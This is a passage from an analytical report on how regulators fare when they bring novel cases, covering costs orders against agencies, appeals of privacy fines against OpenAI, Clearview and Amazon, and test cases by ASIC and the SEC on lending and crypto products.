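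The transfer was a tax payment. Quinn Emanuel, which represented the company and had also represented Qualcomm, says the CFTC eventually conceded that it had heard this from a Canadian regulator before suing. A retired judge whom the court appointed to examine the dispute found that the agency had known about an error in a sworn statement and had not been open about it. According to Finance Magnates, the CFTC placed four lawyers and an investigator on leave a week before he published his recommendation.

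Judge Edward Kiel adopted the recommendation in May 2025, and the CFTC did not object. He dismissed the complaint "with prejudice", so the agency cannot bring the same claims again. The US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Traders Global Group Inc* (2025) limited the fees to what the defendants had spent on seeking sanctions. In July, the judge set the amount at more than $3.1 million, as Reuters' *CFTC ordered to pay $3.1 million legal tab* (2025) reported. Quinn Emanuel calls this the largest financial sanction ever against a US government agency.

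Both courts punished the agencies for what they had told a judge, not for trying a new legal theory. An agency can largely avoid this risk by checking its evidence and correcting mistakes promptly.

The risk is still relevant to AI cases, because an agency may need an emergency order before it understands what happened. Suppose an agency asked a judge to stop a developer from releasing a model because the developer was allegedly deleting records of a failed safety test. If the agency had inferred the deletion from a gap in the records, it would have to tell the judge that. Presenting the inference as a fact might help it win the order but later make it lose the whole case. For the CFTC, losing the chance to prove its fraud claims was probably worse than paying $3.1 million. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, an agency that acted in bad faith also has to pay the award itself.

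### When Australian regulators lose

The Federal Court, where the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sues for penalties, has discretion over costs but normally orders the loser to pay, even when the loser is a regulator. The winner can recover costs that were fair and reasonable, which are usually less than its full legal bill. A party that behaves unreasonably may have to pay more.

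The ACCC had to pay costs in a novel case against Google, which it brought in 2007 over advertisements in Google's search results. For instance, a search for the travel agency Harvey World Travel could produce an advertisement that displayed that name but linked to the website of a competitor, STA Travel. The advertisers had written the misleading text, and the new question was whether Google had also broken the law by displaying it.

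The ACCC lost its claim against Google at trial in 2011 and won on appeal in 2012. In February 2013 the High Court, Australia's highest court, ruled unanimously for Google. It held that users would understand the advertisements as messages from the advertisers, which Google was merely passing on. The court ordered the ACCC to pay Google's costs, even though the ACCC's win on appeal shows that its theory was arguable.

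The parties often agree on the amount after the judgment, so the public may learn who has to pay but not how much. The sums can be large. If an AI developer spent A$8 million on its defence and recovered 60%, for example, the regulator would owe A$4.8 million.

The same rule lets a regulator recover costs when it wins, which the earlier hypothetical example left out. If that agency could recover 60% of its £4 million costs after a win, it would need a 48% chance of success to break even, compared with 53% without recovery. The benefit is greatest in strong cases. The ACCC has won most of its non-merger cases, so it probably gains more from costs orders in ordinary cases than it loses.

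The court can depart from the usual order by dividing the costs if each side wins on some issues, or by setting a maximum in advance. A cap could help a regulator seek a ruling on a new AI question without risking an unlimited bill, but it would also limit what the regulator could recover if it won. The Australian government gives the ACCC and the financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, dedicated money for major litigation, which reduces the risk to their ordinary budgets.

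### The four systems compared

| Jurisdiction | Starting point | Usual amount | Main exceptions | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Loser pays in competition appeals | Often far less than the claim; at most about half in the first phenytoin appeal | Each side normally pays its own costs in the privacy and financial services tribunals | For the CMA, mainly the Treasury, through lower income from fines |
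| EU | Loser pays | A small part of a large claim; Qualcomm received 6.5% | Courts can split costs; interest on a repaid fine is separate and can be much larger | The EU budget, with interest deducted from revenue until the end of 2027 |
| United States (federal agencies) | Each side pays its own lawyers | Little or nothing to a large company | Fees for small parties if the agency's position was not substantially justified; bad faith, which cost the SEC $1.8 million and the CFTC $3.1 million | The agency, for awards to small parties and for bad faith |
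| Australia | Loser pays in the Federal Court | Reasonable costs, usually less than the full bill | Split costs, advance caps, and higher awards for unreasonable conduct | The regulator, with help from dedicated litigation funding |

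## Privacy fines against AI companies on appeal

Privacy regulators rarely have to pay a company's legal costs when they lose. Britain's First-tier Tribunal normally leaves each side to pay its own costs, and a Rome court did the same in March 2026 when it annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI. Regulators face greater risks from delay and from rulings that they had no power to act. In two of the five cases in this table, no court has yet decided whether the company broke privacy law.

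| Case | Regulator's decision | Latest ruling | What judges have decided about the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | €15 million fine, November 2024 | Annulled, March 2026 | Nothing |
| Clearview AI, Britain | £7.5 million fine, May 2022 | Sent back to the lower tribunal, October 2025 | Only that British law applies to it |
| Clearview AI, Australia | Order to stop and delete, October 2021 | Upheld in part, May 2023 | It collected sensitive data without consent |
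| Bunnings, Australia | Finding of breach, 2024 | Upheld in part, February 2026 | It could scan faces but should have told customers |
| Amazon, Luxembourg | €746 million fine, July 2021 | Fine annulled, March 2026 | It broke the law |

### The one-stop-shop rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. National authorities enforce the regulation, so a company with users in every member state could face more than two dozen investigations of the same conduct. The one-stop-shop rule exists to prevent this. It works in stages:

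1. While a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act on what happens to people in its own country.
2. Once the company has a main or only establishment in a member state, that country's authority becomes the lead authority for data processing that affects several countries.
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
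4. If they object and cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings all the authorities together, settles the dispute.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, and the company can appeal in that country's courts.

Other authorities can still handle a matter that affects only their own country, take urgent provisional measures, or act if the lead authority declines the case.

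The rule gives Ireland an unusually large role because Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters there. However, the board can overrule Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In a case about WhatsApp, it made the DPC impose a much larger fine than the DPC had proposed (PPC Land, 2026).

The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company sets up its first EU establishment while an investigation is under way, as OpenAI did during the Italian investigation of ChatGPT.

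### Italy's ban and fine

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports about the fault prompted an investigation by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, according to its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

Within ten days, on 30 March, the authority, known as the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a series of changes, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of the month.

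The investigation then slowed down. The Garante sent OpenAI more questions in October 2023 and opened formal penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing that March and at a hearing in April. The Garante issued its decision on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban, and published it in December.

The Garante found that OpenAI had started using personal data to train its models without first identifying a legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach, had not properly explained how it used data and had no system for checking users' ages. It said OpenAI had also not carried out the publicity campaign in the Italian media that the 2023 order required. In addition to the €15 million fine, it ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

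The Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe covering the period when companies first released generative AI to the public, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023. After the fine, a representative of another member state's authority said on a call that its decision on OpenAI was ready, but no other authority published one.

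OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. In March 2025, the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, payable on demand by a bank or insurer if OpenAI lost. Italy therefore had no money to return after the annulment, unlike the European Commission in the Intel case. But the two suspensions also meant that no part of the 2024 decision ever took effect.

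### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. The judge accepted the first, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not consider the others. She announced the result on 18 March 2026, and her reasons became public on 28 May.

OpenAI set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. The Irish DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened penalty proceedings. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, held that the Garante had opened those proceedings lawfully but should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the DPC recognised the establishment.

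The Garante had anticipated the problem. It sent the Irish regulator the material on breaches it thought were continuing, and kept the material on those it considered to have ended before 15 February. It argued that OpenAI could not benefit from the one-stop-shop for its conduct before it had an EU establishment.

The judge relied instead on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. The board wrote that if a company creates its first EU establishment during a proceeding, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR.

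The two sides disagreed about the board's statement that the question arose "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante inferred that the opinion did not cover completed ones. The judge thought "mainly" implied the opposite, since it left room for other kinds of breach. She also pointed out that several other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

Her practical argument was more persuasive than her reading of a single word. If competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act. That could be very difficult in an AI case, because a developer may finish training a model on personal data in one year and sell access to it for several more. Lawyers could argue at length over when any breach stopped.

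The argument is weaker for the unreported data breach. A company normally has 72 hours to report one, so a court could establish from the dates that the deadline passed on about 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI's Irish company came into existence.

### Whether anyone can still act

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the case "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can, because in their view the Irish Data Protection Commission's power comes from the company's establishment in Ireland and cannot extend to conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If they are right, the ruling removed Italy's power to punish that conduct without giving it to anyone else.

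If Christakis and Monga are right, the ruling also lets other companies escape punishment. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek opened a genuine subsidiary in one member state and that country's authority recognised it a month before the first fine, all those investigations would have to move to that authority. The new lead authority might then be unable to punish anything DeepSeek had done earlier.

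The board's opinion suggests otherwise, because the board expects the new lead authority to continue the transferred proceeding. Much of the conduct in an AI case may also be ongoing, in which case the DPC could act whichever view is correct. The serious gap would be for short breaches that occurred during a product's launch and have since ended. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU, and Christakis and Monga suggest that a national court should ask it to.

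For now, the ruling gives national authorities a reason to hurry. Under the judge's reasoning, the Garante would have kept its competence if it had made its final decision before 15 February 2024. A regulator that spends another year strengthening its evidence may improve its chance of winning on the facts but increase its risk of losing competence to another country's regulator. As in *Illumina/Grail*, better evidence would not have helped on competence, which decided the case.

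The Garante could have appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, but it is unclear whether it did. In late November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) showed no step after the annulment, and no appeal appears to have been reported elsewhere. The Garante has continued to pursue AI companies. By July 2026, it had fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

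Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has shown little public sign of taking up the OpenAI case. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced that year, and none concerns OpenAI. No Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch appears to have come out by early December 2026, though the DPC may be working on the files without saying so. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million, and it reported that companies were suing it more often over its inquiries.

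### Clearview in Britain

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its software converts each face into a set of measurements, so a police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person and find other pictures of that person online. Britain's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022, when its database contained more than 20 billion images. The Commissioner also ordered Clearview to stop collecting the data of people in Britain and to delete what it already had.

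Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which first considered whether British data protection law covered the company. By then, Clearview sold its service only to government bodies outside Britain and the EU that dealt with crime and national security.

The law can apply to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. In October 2023, the tribunal agreed that Clearview's processing did, because its customers used the results to find out what people were doing. But it cancelled the fine and the order because it held that the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments, and therefore did not cover Clearview's processing for them.

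The Commissioner appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling in October 2025. It held that a private company does not gain a foreign state's exemption by selling to that state. It also interpreted monitoring broadly, saying it can include automatically collecting and sorting data for someone to use later. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

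Clearview's appeal on jurisdiction is still pending in the Court of Appeal. More than four years after the fine, no British tribunal has decided whether Clearview needed people's consent, whether it had another legal basis, or whether £7.5 million was a reasonable penalty. If the Commissioner wins in the Court of Appeal, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to hear those arguments, and either side could then appeal again.

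The delay has produced an Upper Tribunal ruling that, if it stands, will help the Commissioner in other cases against foreign companies that profile people in Britain. The ruling may be less useful against the developer of a language model. Training on public web pages involves collecting personal data on a huge scale, but a developer could argue that it is trying to learn how language works, not to monitor anyone.

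### Clearview and Bunnings in Australia

The British and Australian regulators investigated Clearview together, but the Australian case reached the substantive issues much sooner. In October 2021, the Australian Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached the Privacy Act and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held. Clearview asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review the decision on its merits.

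In May 2023, the tribunal ruled on both Clearview's connection with Australia and its conduct. Clearview had no Australian customers left, but the tribunal held that the Privacy Act applied because the company was still collecting images from servers in Australia as part of its business. The tribunal agreed with the Commissioner's central finding that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent, but not with every other finding. Clearview abandoned its challenge that August, which left the 2021 order standing.

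The ruling on consent came 19 months after the Commissioner's decision. Trying jurisdiction separately, as the British tribunal did, can avoid a long hearing if the regulator turns out to lack it. But when a higher court disagrees about jurisdiction, the parties have spent years on appeals and still face the main hearing.

The Australian regulator then stopped pursuing Clearview in August 2024, when Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind announced that further action was not warranted at that time. She said she had considered whether to put more resources into pursuing a company that her office had already investigated, and that faced regulators in at least three other jurisdictions and a class action in the United States. She also said that other companies had adopted similar methods of collecting data to develop generative AI, and promised guidance for them.

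The order remained in force, but the regulator would not spend more money finding out whether Clearview obeyed it. An Australian regulator has limited means of forcing an American company with no local office to delete a database. The benefit of winning (B in the earlier formula) is therefore smaller than the wording of the order suggests, even if the agency's legal position is strong.

Kind brought a case against Bunnings, a hardware chain with plenty of assets in Australia. Between 2018 and 2021, Bunnings used facial recognition in more than 60 stores. The system scanned every customer's face and compared it with a list of people the company associated with theft, violence or threats. If there was no match, it deleted the scan within a fraction of a second. In 2024, Kind found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent and had not properly told customers about it.

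In February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which had replaced the earlier tribunal, upheld only some of the findings against Bunnings. It agreed that even a momentary scan collected sensitive information and that Bunnings had failed to inform customers adequately. But it held that the violence and repeated theft in Bunnings' stores justified scanning without consent, which the Privacy Act allows in some situations involving crime or serious threats to safety.

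Kind lost on the most important point because the tribunal did its own weighing of staff safety against customers' privacy and reached a different answer. On judicial review, her assessment would have been more likely to stand, provided it was rational and she had read the exception correctly. Still, about 15 months after she published her decision, Australian retailers knew that they could sometimes scan faces and had to tell people about it. The Italian case has not given OpenAI's developers or users a similar answer.

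### Amazon's fine and the question of fault

A case about advertising, not AI, shows that a court can largely uphold a regulator's finding and still annul the fine. In July 2021, Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million for using personal data to target advertisements without proper consent. In March 2026, the Luxembourg Administrative Court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the GDPR but annulled the whole fine.

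The Luxembourg regulator had treated Amazon as liable for a fine simply because there was a breach. It had not properly examined whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, or whether the penalty was proportionate. The Court of Justice confirmed that a GDPR fine requires intention or negligence in December 2023, more than two years after the regulator's decision. The regulator, like the Commission in the Intel case, therefore partly lost because the courts clarified the law during the appeal.

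The authority can now reconsider the penalty. In the meantime, it can rely on the court's ruling on the lawfulness of Amazon's advertising when it brings cases against other companies. The Italian result was roughly the opposite, since the court annulled the fine without addressing OpenAI's conduct.

A developer facing the first fine for a particular use of data has limited room to argue that nobody knew the practice was unlawful and that it therefore could not have been negligent. The Court of Justice has held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR. A regulator with a novel AI case therefore needs evidence of what the developer knew, such as internal warnings or earlier guidance, as well as evidence of what it did.

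The Amazon and OpenAI rulings cancelled €761 million in fines within a week. PPC Land also reports an estimate by the firm Alliance Risk that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. An announced fine is therefore a poor guide to what a company will pay, or when. The estimate includes appeals that regulators may win, so it does not measure how often they lose.

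Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has announced €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. The privacy group noyb says only 0.6% of the fines on major companies had been collected, and regards this as a failure of enforcement. Appeals explain much of the gap, because fines reach the Irish treasury only after a court has confirmed them.

### Changes without a final fine

The Garante's temporary ban changed ChatGPT more than its fine did. Within weeks of the March 2023 order, OpenAI published a privacy notice for users and non-users, introduced age checks and let people opt out of having their conversations used for training. According to Chiara (2025), OpenAI also named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, which under the GDPR requires a company to weigh its own needs against people's rights. It also created a form for people who objected to the use of their data.

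OpenAI made these changes to return to the Italian market and kept them while it fought the fine. The court's later ruling on competence did not undo them. But the Garante did not get everything it had asked for, as the dispute over the publicity campaign showed, and it never obtained a ruling on whether legitimate interest was a sufficient basis for training.

Ireland's DPC has relied heavily on negotiation. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. During the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the board issued that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum judged that the new conditions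 "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal.

The DPC took a harder line with the social network X. In August 2024, it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its affiliate xAI. This was the first time a lead authority had used its emergency powers against AI training. X agreed to suspend the processing while the court considered the matter, then made the commitment permanent, and the case ended in September.

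The commitment quickly stopped one use of data, but it applied only to posts that X had processed between May and August 2024 and did not settle what X could do next. In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok. In February 2026, it opened another after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The DPC said it would examine whether X had designed the service with data protection in mind and assessed the risks beforehand.

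### What speed costs in precedent

The Italian ban and the Irish case against X each produced results in about a month. Meta's pause lasted nearly a year, but it began before the company had trained on the data, and removing someone's information from a finished model is much harder than leaving it out. In contrast, the Information Commissioner has been defending the Clearview fine since 2022.

A company also has less reason to appeal against changes it has agreed to. But an agreement binds only that company. A rival can continue the same practice, and the regulator's next case will be as novel as the first. The public may not learn what the regulator gave up, and people who object to the result have no reasoned judgment to challenge.

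The earlier invented example can give a rough idea of when a precedent is worth waiting for. Suppose an agreement would secure 60% of the £20 million benefit within two months, while a formal case would take four years and have a 40% chance of success. At a discount rate of 25% a year, the agreement is worth £11.6 million today and the formal case £3.3 million, before legal costs. To match the agreement, a win would have to bring benefits of about £71 million. It could do so if it also changed the conduct of three or four other developers, which is possible because most of them train on personal data from the public web.

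Negotiation can also produce guidance. The DPC's discussions with Meta led to the board's 2024 opinion, which explains how the GDPR applies to training and using AI models. The opinion does not bind any court, but the Rome judge based the OpenAI decision largely on another non-binding opinion by the same board, so a regulator or developer could reasonably expect a court to take this one seriously.

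A regulator can reach an agreement with a company and still pursue a formal decision later. The DPC first stopped X from using one set of posts, then opened an inquiry that could end in a fine. If X appeals, the earlier commitment will still apply, and the Irish courts may have to decide whether a company can lawfully train a chatbot on its users' public posts.

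## Test cases brought by financial regulators

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, once relied heavily on negotiated outcomes, much as Ireland's privacy regulator did with Meta. After a public inquiry criticised it for this in 2018, ASIC announced that it would take unclear points of law to court. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied a statute from the 1930s to crypto tokens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested a new way of ordering a firm to compensate its investors.

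### "Why not litigate?"

Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, led Australia's Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry. Its final report (2019) repeated his criticism that ASIC's first thought on finding misconduct seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?" Hayne warned that a regulator that always prefers to negotiate risks capture, where it starts to serve the firms it regulates. He also noted that a firm may pay less to put a breach right than it gained from it. ASIC often had good evidence for going to court, because firms had reported most of the possible breaches themselves.

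The preference for settling also left the law unclear. Monash Lens' *Banking royal commission* argued that ASIC had brought only the rarest and safest cases, leaving the boundaries of the law untested.

ASIC adopted a policy called "why not litigate?" in October 2018. Hughes (2019), then an ASIC commissioner, explained in *ASIC’s approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission* that once ASIC thought a breach was more likely than not and that pursuing it would be in the public interest, it had to ask itself why it should not sue. He denied that this meant suing over everything, and he rejected Hayne's description of ASIC's earlier approach. But he said ASIC would continue to pursue cases "where the law is unclear", because companies need judges to clarify it as much as the regulator does. The government had given ASIC A$404 million over four years to expand its work.

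Hughes gave two examples of such cases, and ASIC had just lost both. In one, the High Court decided four to three that a trader had not acted unconscionably in how he gave credit to mostly Aboriginal customers in remote South Australia. The other was against Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks.

### The Westpac case

Australian law requires lenders to make reasonable inquiries about a borrower's finances and assess whether a loan would be unsuitable. Westpac made that assessment with an automated system that used an index of household spending. ASIC thought the index was too low and the bank should have used the living expenses borrowers had declared. It alleged that Westpac had broken the law 261,987 times between 2011 and 2015.

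ASIC filed the case in March 2017, before it adopted the new policy. Justice Nye Perram dismissed it in August 2019, holding that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process". He reasoned that someone who eats wagyu beef and drinks fine shiraz can give them up to pay for a house, so past spending may be a poor guide to whether they can afford a loan. ASIC lost its appeal by two votes to one in June 2020 and had to pay the bank's costs. *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed* (Hilder and Standen, 2020) reports that the majority found no basis in the statute for a reading as prescriptive as ASIC's.

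ASIC could have asked the High Court to hear a further appeal, and one judge had already agreed with ASIC. ASIC (2020) said it would not do so because of the extra time this would take in difficult economic circumstances. Citing unnamed sources, Kehoe (2020) reported in *Regulator won't appeal 'wagyu and shiraz' case* that the heads of the central bank and the Treasury had privately warned ASIC that an appeal could discourage lending during the pandemic. A large majority of ASIC's commissioners then voted against appealing. Neither account mentions legal costs as a reason.

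ASIC reviewed its guidance to lenders and left any change in the law to Parliament. That September, the government proposed to abolish most of the responsible lending rules, but Parliament never passed the bill. Politicians may try to weaken a regulator that brings ambitious cases, as the US Federal Trade Commission found after the 1970s.

ASIC dropped its "why not litigate?" policy in August 2021, two months after new leaders took over. Matthews (2021), in *ASIC ditches ‘why not litigate’ stance as government prioritises economy*, linked the change to the government's focus on recovery from the pandemic. But the official policy was a poor guide to how much ASIC would litigate. Longo (2026), in *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, Opening Statement*, reported that ASIC opened 252 formal investigations in 2024–25, compared with 110 in 2020–21. In 2025–26 courts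 ordered companies and individuals to pay a record A$830 million in civil penalties in ASIC's cases.

### A fund for large cases

ASIC pays for major cases partly from its Enforcement Special Account, which also lets it move money to new priorities during the year. In May 2026, ASIC's outgoing chair, Joe Longo, told a parliamentary committee that the account would fall by the end of June to the minimum ASIC needed to hold in case courts ruled against it. He blamed the number and complexity of ASIC's cases and government savings measures. He said ASIC could not keep up its current level of enforcement without more money.

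The risk of a costs order can limit an agency's work before it has lost a case. Suppose a regulator had A$40 million for litigation and had to reserve A$30 million for costs it might owe in pending cases. It could spend only A$10 million on new cases, even if it later won all the pending ones.

The Treasury disagreed with Longo that ASIC was short of money. Its spokesperson said ASIC "continues to be well funded", according to Capital Brief's *Treasury dismisses Longo’s concerns over ASIC’s depleted litigation war chest*. Both had an obvious interest in the position they took on whether ASIC needed more money.

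Even record penalties add nothing to the account, because ASIC does not get the money. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, however, can deduct its outside legal costs from the fines it collects.

The financial industry pays much of ASIC's budget through annual levies. ASIC (2025) counts money the government puts into special accounts of this kind as a cost to recover from industry, even if ASIC does not spend it that year. If that includes the Enforcement Special Account, regulated firms ultimately pay for the cases ASIC loses. But ASIC could still run short in the meantime, because the government decides how much to put into the account.

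### Block Earner and Finder

Two of ASIC's recent test cases concerned crypto products that resembled savings accounts. From March to November 2022, a company trading as Block Earner let customers pay in Australian dollars, which it converted into a cryptocurrency they chose. It paid a fixed rate of return in that cryptocurrency, then converted everything back to dollars when the customer withdrew. Block Earner had no financial services licence, which it needed only if the product was a "financial product". Under the Corporations Act 2001, that term covers arrangements in which one person contributes money and another uses it to generate a return for the contributor.

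| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Federal Court | The product needed a licence |
| June 2024 | Federal Court | No penalty |
| April 2025 | Full Federal Court | No licence needed; ASIC to pay costs |
| June 2026 | High Court | Licence needed, by seven votes to none |

According to the High Court of Australia's summary of *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Web3 Ventures Pty Ltd* (2026), Block Earner used its customers' dollars to make a return for them as well as a profit for itself, which was enough to meet the definition. The product was also a derivative, because how many dollars a customer got back depended on an exchange rate. ASIC (2026) said the ruling confirmed that the definition is "broad and technology neutral" and covers new products without an amendment to the Act.

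ASIC had asked for a penalty of only A$350,000, according to Piper Alderman's *Federal Court Block Earner dodges the chopping block*. It would make little sense to take a case through three levels of court for that sum, so almost all the benefit came from the precedent. ASIC won the final appeal but still had to pay Block Earner's costs of it, because the High Court had made this a condition of hearing the appeal (ASIC, 2025). Such a condition is fair to a small company whose case the regulator is using to clarify the law for everyone, but it makes test cases more expensive.

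Block Earner may still pay no penalty. The first judge excused it because it had acted honestly and not carelessly, and LSJ's *Old laws, new assets* notes that it had followed advice from a leading law firm. ASIC also appealed against that decision, and the High Court sent the question of whether to excuse Block Earner back to the Full Federal Court. A company in a novel case will often have taken legal advice, so a regulator may win on the law but get no penalty.

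The second case concerned Finder Earn, which also ran for most of 2022. Customers exchanged dollars for TrueAUD, a digital token tied to the Australian dollar, and lent the tokens to the company for a return. ASIC argued that this was a debenture, a type of debt that a company owes to people who deposit money with it or lend it money. ASIC lost at trial and again on appeal in July 2025, when the Federal Court of Australia (2025) ordered it to pay the company's costs. According to Hamilton Locke's *Strike 2 Full Federal Court finds Finder Earn is not a debenture*, the judges held that customers had lent property, because the tokens were not money, and that paying in dollars was a separate step.

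The two products were similar, but ASIC relied on different definitions. Finder won with an argument based on the word "money" in the definition of a debenture. That argument was not available under the broader definition in the Block Earner case. A regulator bringing a case about a new technology can therefore lose because it relied on the wrong part of a statute, even if another part would have applied.

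In April 2026, Parliament passed a law on platforms that hold digital assets, without waiting for the High Court to rule. The law will take effect a year later. The Block Earner ruling still matters because it interprets a definition that covers every kind of financial product.

### The SEC and crypto tokens

American securities law also begins with a broad definition. A company that sells a "security" to the public must register the sale with the SEC and publish information about itself, unless an exemption applies. The Securities Act of 1933 lists "investment contract" as one kind of security but doesn't define the term. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a company sold strips of a Florida orange grove to buyers, most of whom left the company to tend the trees and share out the profits. The Supreme Court held that this was an investment contract because the buyers had put money into a common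 enterprise and expected profits from the efforts of others.

The SEC argued that many crypto tokens met the same test. In March 2021 it sued LBRY, a New Hampshire company that ran a video-sharing network. LBRY replied that people used its tokens on the network, for example to reward video creators. It also said it had no fair warning, because the SEC's earlier cases had mostly involved companies that sold tokens to raise money before launching a product. Judge Paul Barbadoro rejected both arguments in November 2022. He found that LBRY had encouraged buyers to expect its work to make the tokens more valuable, and that a useful token can still be sold as an investment. He also held that it was fair to apply a test that courts had used for more than 70 years.

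The SEC first asked for $22 million from LBRY, then reduced its request to $111,614 because the company had little money. The judge ordered that amount in July 2023, and LBRY later shut down. Winning against such a small company gave the SEC a useful judgment, but that judgment did not bind other judges.

Ripple had far more money to spend on its defence. In December 2020, the SEC accused it of raising over $1.3 billion through unregistered sales of a token called XRP. In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions were investment contracts, because those buyers knew they were funding the company and could expect its work to raise the price. She ruled that Ripple's sales to the public on exchanges were not, because those buyers did not know whether the seller was Ripple or a stranger. Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court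 refused to draw that distinction in a case against another crypto company, Terraform Labs.

In 2024, Judge Torres ordered Ripple to pay a $125 million penalty, although the SEC had asked for almost $2 billion in total. Both sides appealed.

In June 2023, the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for running an unregistered exchange, among other things, in a case that could have affected the whole industry. Coinbase argued that people who buy a token on an exchange have no contract with its creator. In March 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that *Howey* does not require a formal contract and let most of the case proceed, though she dismissed a claim about Coinbase's digital wallet. The ruling addressed only whether the SEC's allegations could succeed if proved, and no trial followed. In January 2025, she allowed Coinbase to take the legal question to an appeals court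 early.

### What changed in 2025

That appeal never went ahead. Gary Gensler, the SEC chair who had brought the Coinbase case, left when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The new leadership dropped the case on 27 February. The agency said its decision rested on its plans to reform crypto regulation, "not on any assessment of the merits". It also dropped its cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance.

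| Case | What judges decided | What the SEC did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LBRY | The company had sold unregistered securities | Nothing, because the case was over |
| Ripple | Sales to institutions broke the law, but sales on exchanges did not | Agreed to a lower penalty, which the judge refused, then dropped its appeal |
| Coinbase | Most of the SEC's claims could proceed | Dropped the case |

The SEC and Ripple agreed to reduce the $125 million penalty to $50 million and asked Torres to lift her order against further violations. She refused in June 2025 because two parties cannot cancel a court's final judgment merely by agreeing to. The SEC's new leaders therefore could not undo this judgment, though they could abandon cases that had not reached one. Both sides dropped their appeals that August, so the full penalty and the order remained.

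The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that the SEC's theory was wrong. Judges had accepted much of it, though they disagreed about sales on exchanges. By withdrawing, the SEC lost the chance of an appeals court ruling that would have settled that point for a large part of the country. Australia got such a ruling because ASIC kept the Block Earner case going for more than three and a half years, including through a change of ASIC chair in the case's final month.

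Political risk is hard for an agency to factor into its chances of winning, because it has little to do with the quality of the case. If the hypothetical agency with a 70% chance in court also faced a 25% chance that new leaders would drop the case, its overall chance of winning would fall to about 53%. Smaller or quicker cases carry less of this risk. The SEC won its judgment against LBRY in 20 months, while the Coinbase case was still unresolved after about the same time.

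Legal costs and the right to a jury had little to do with these results. Each side paid its own lawyers, and the SEC had sued in court from the start, so the *Jarkesy* ruling on in-house penalties did not affect these cases. The SEC had to pay fees in the DEBT Box crypto case because its lawyers had misled a judge.

### Britain's Upper Tribunal

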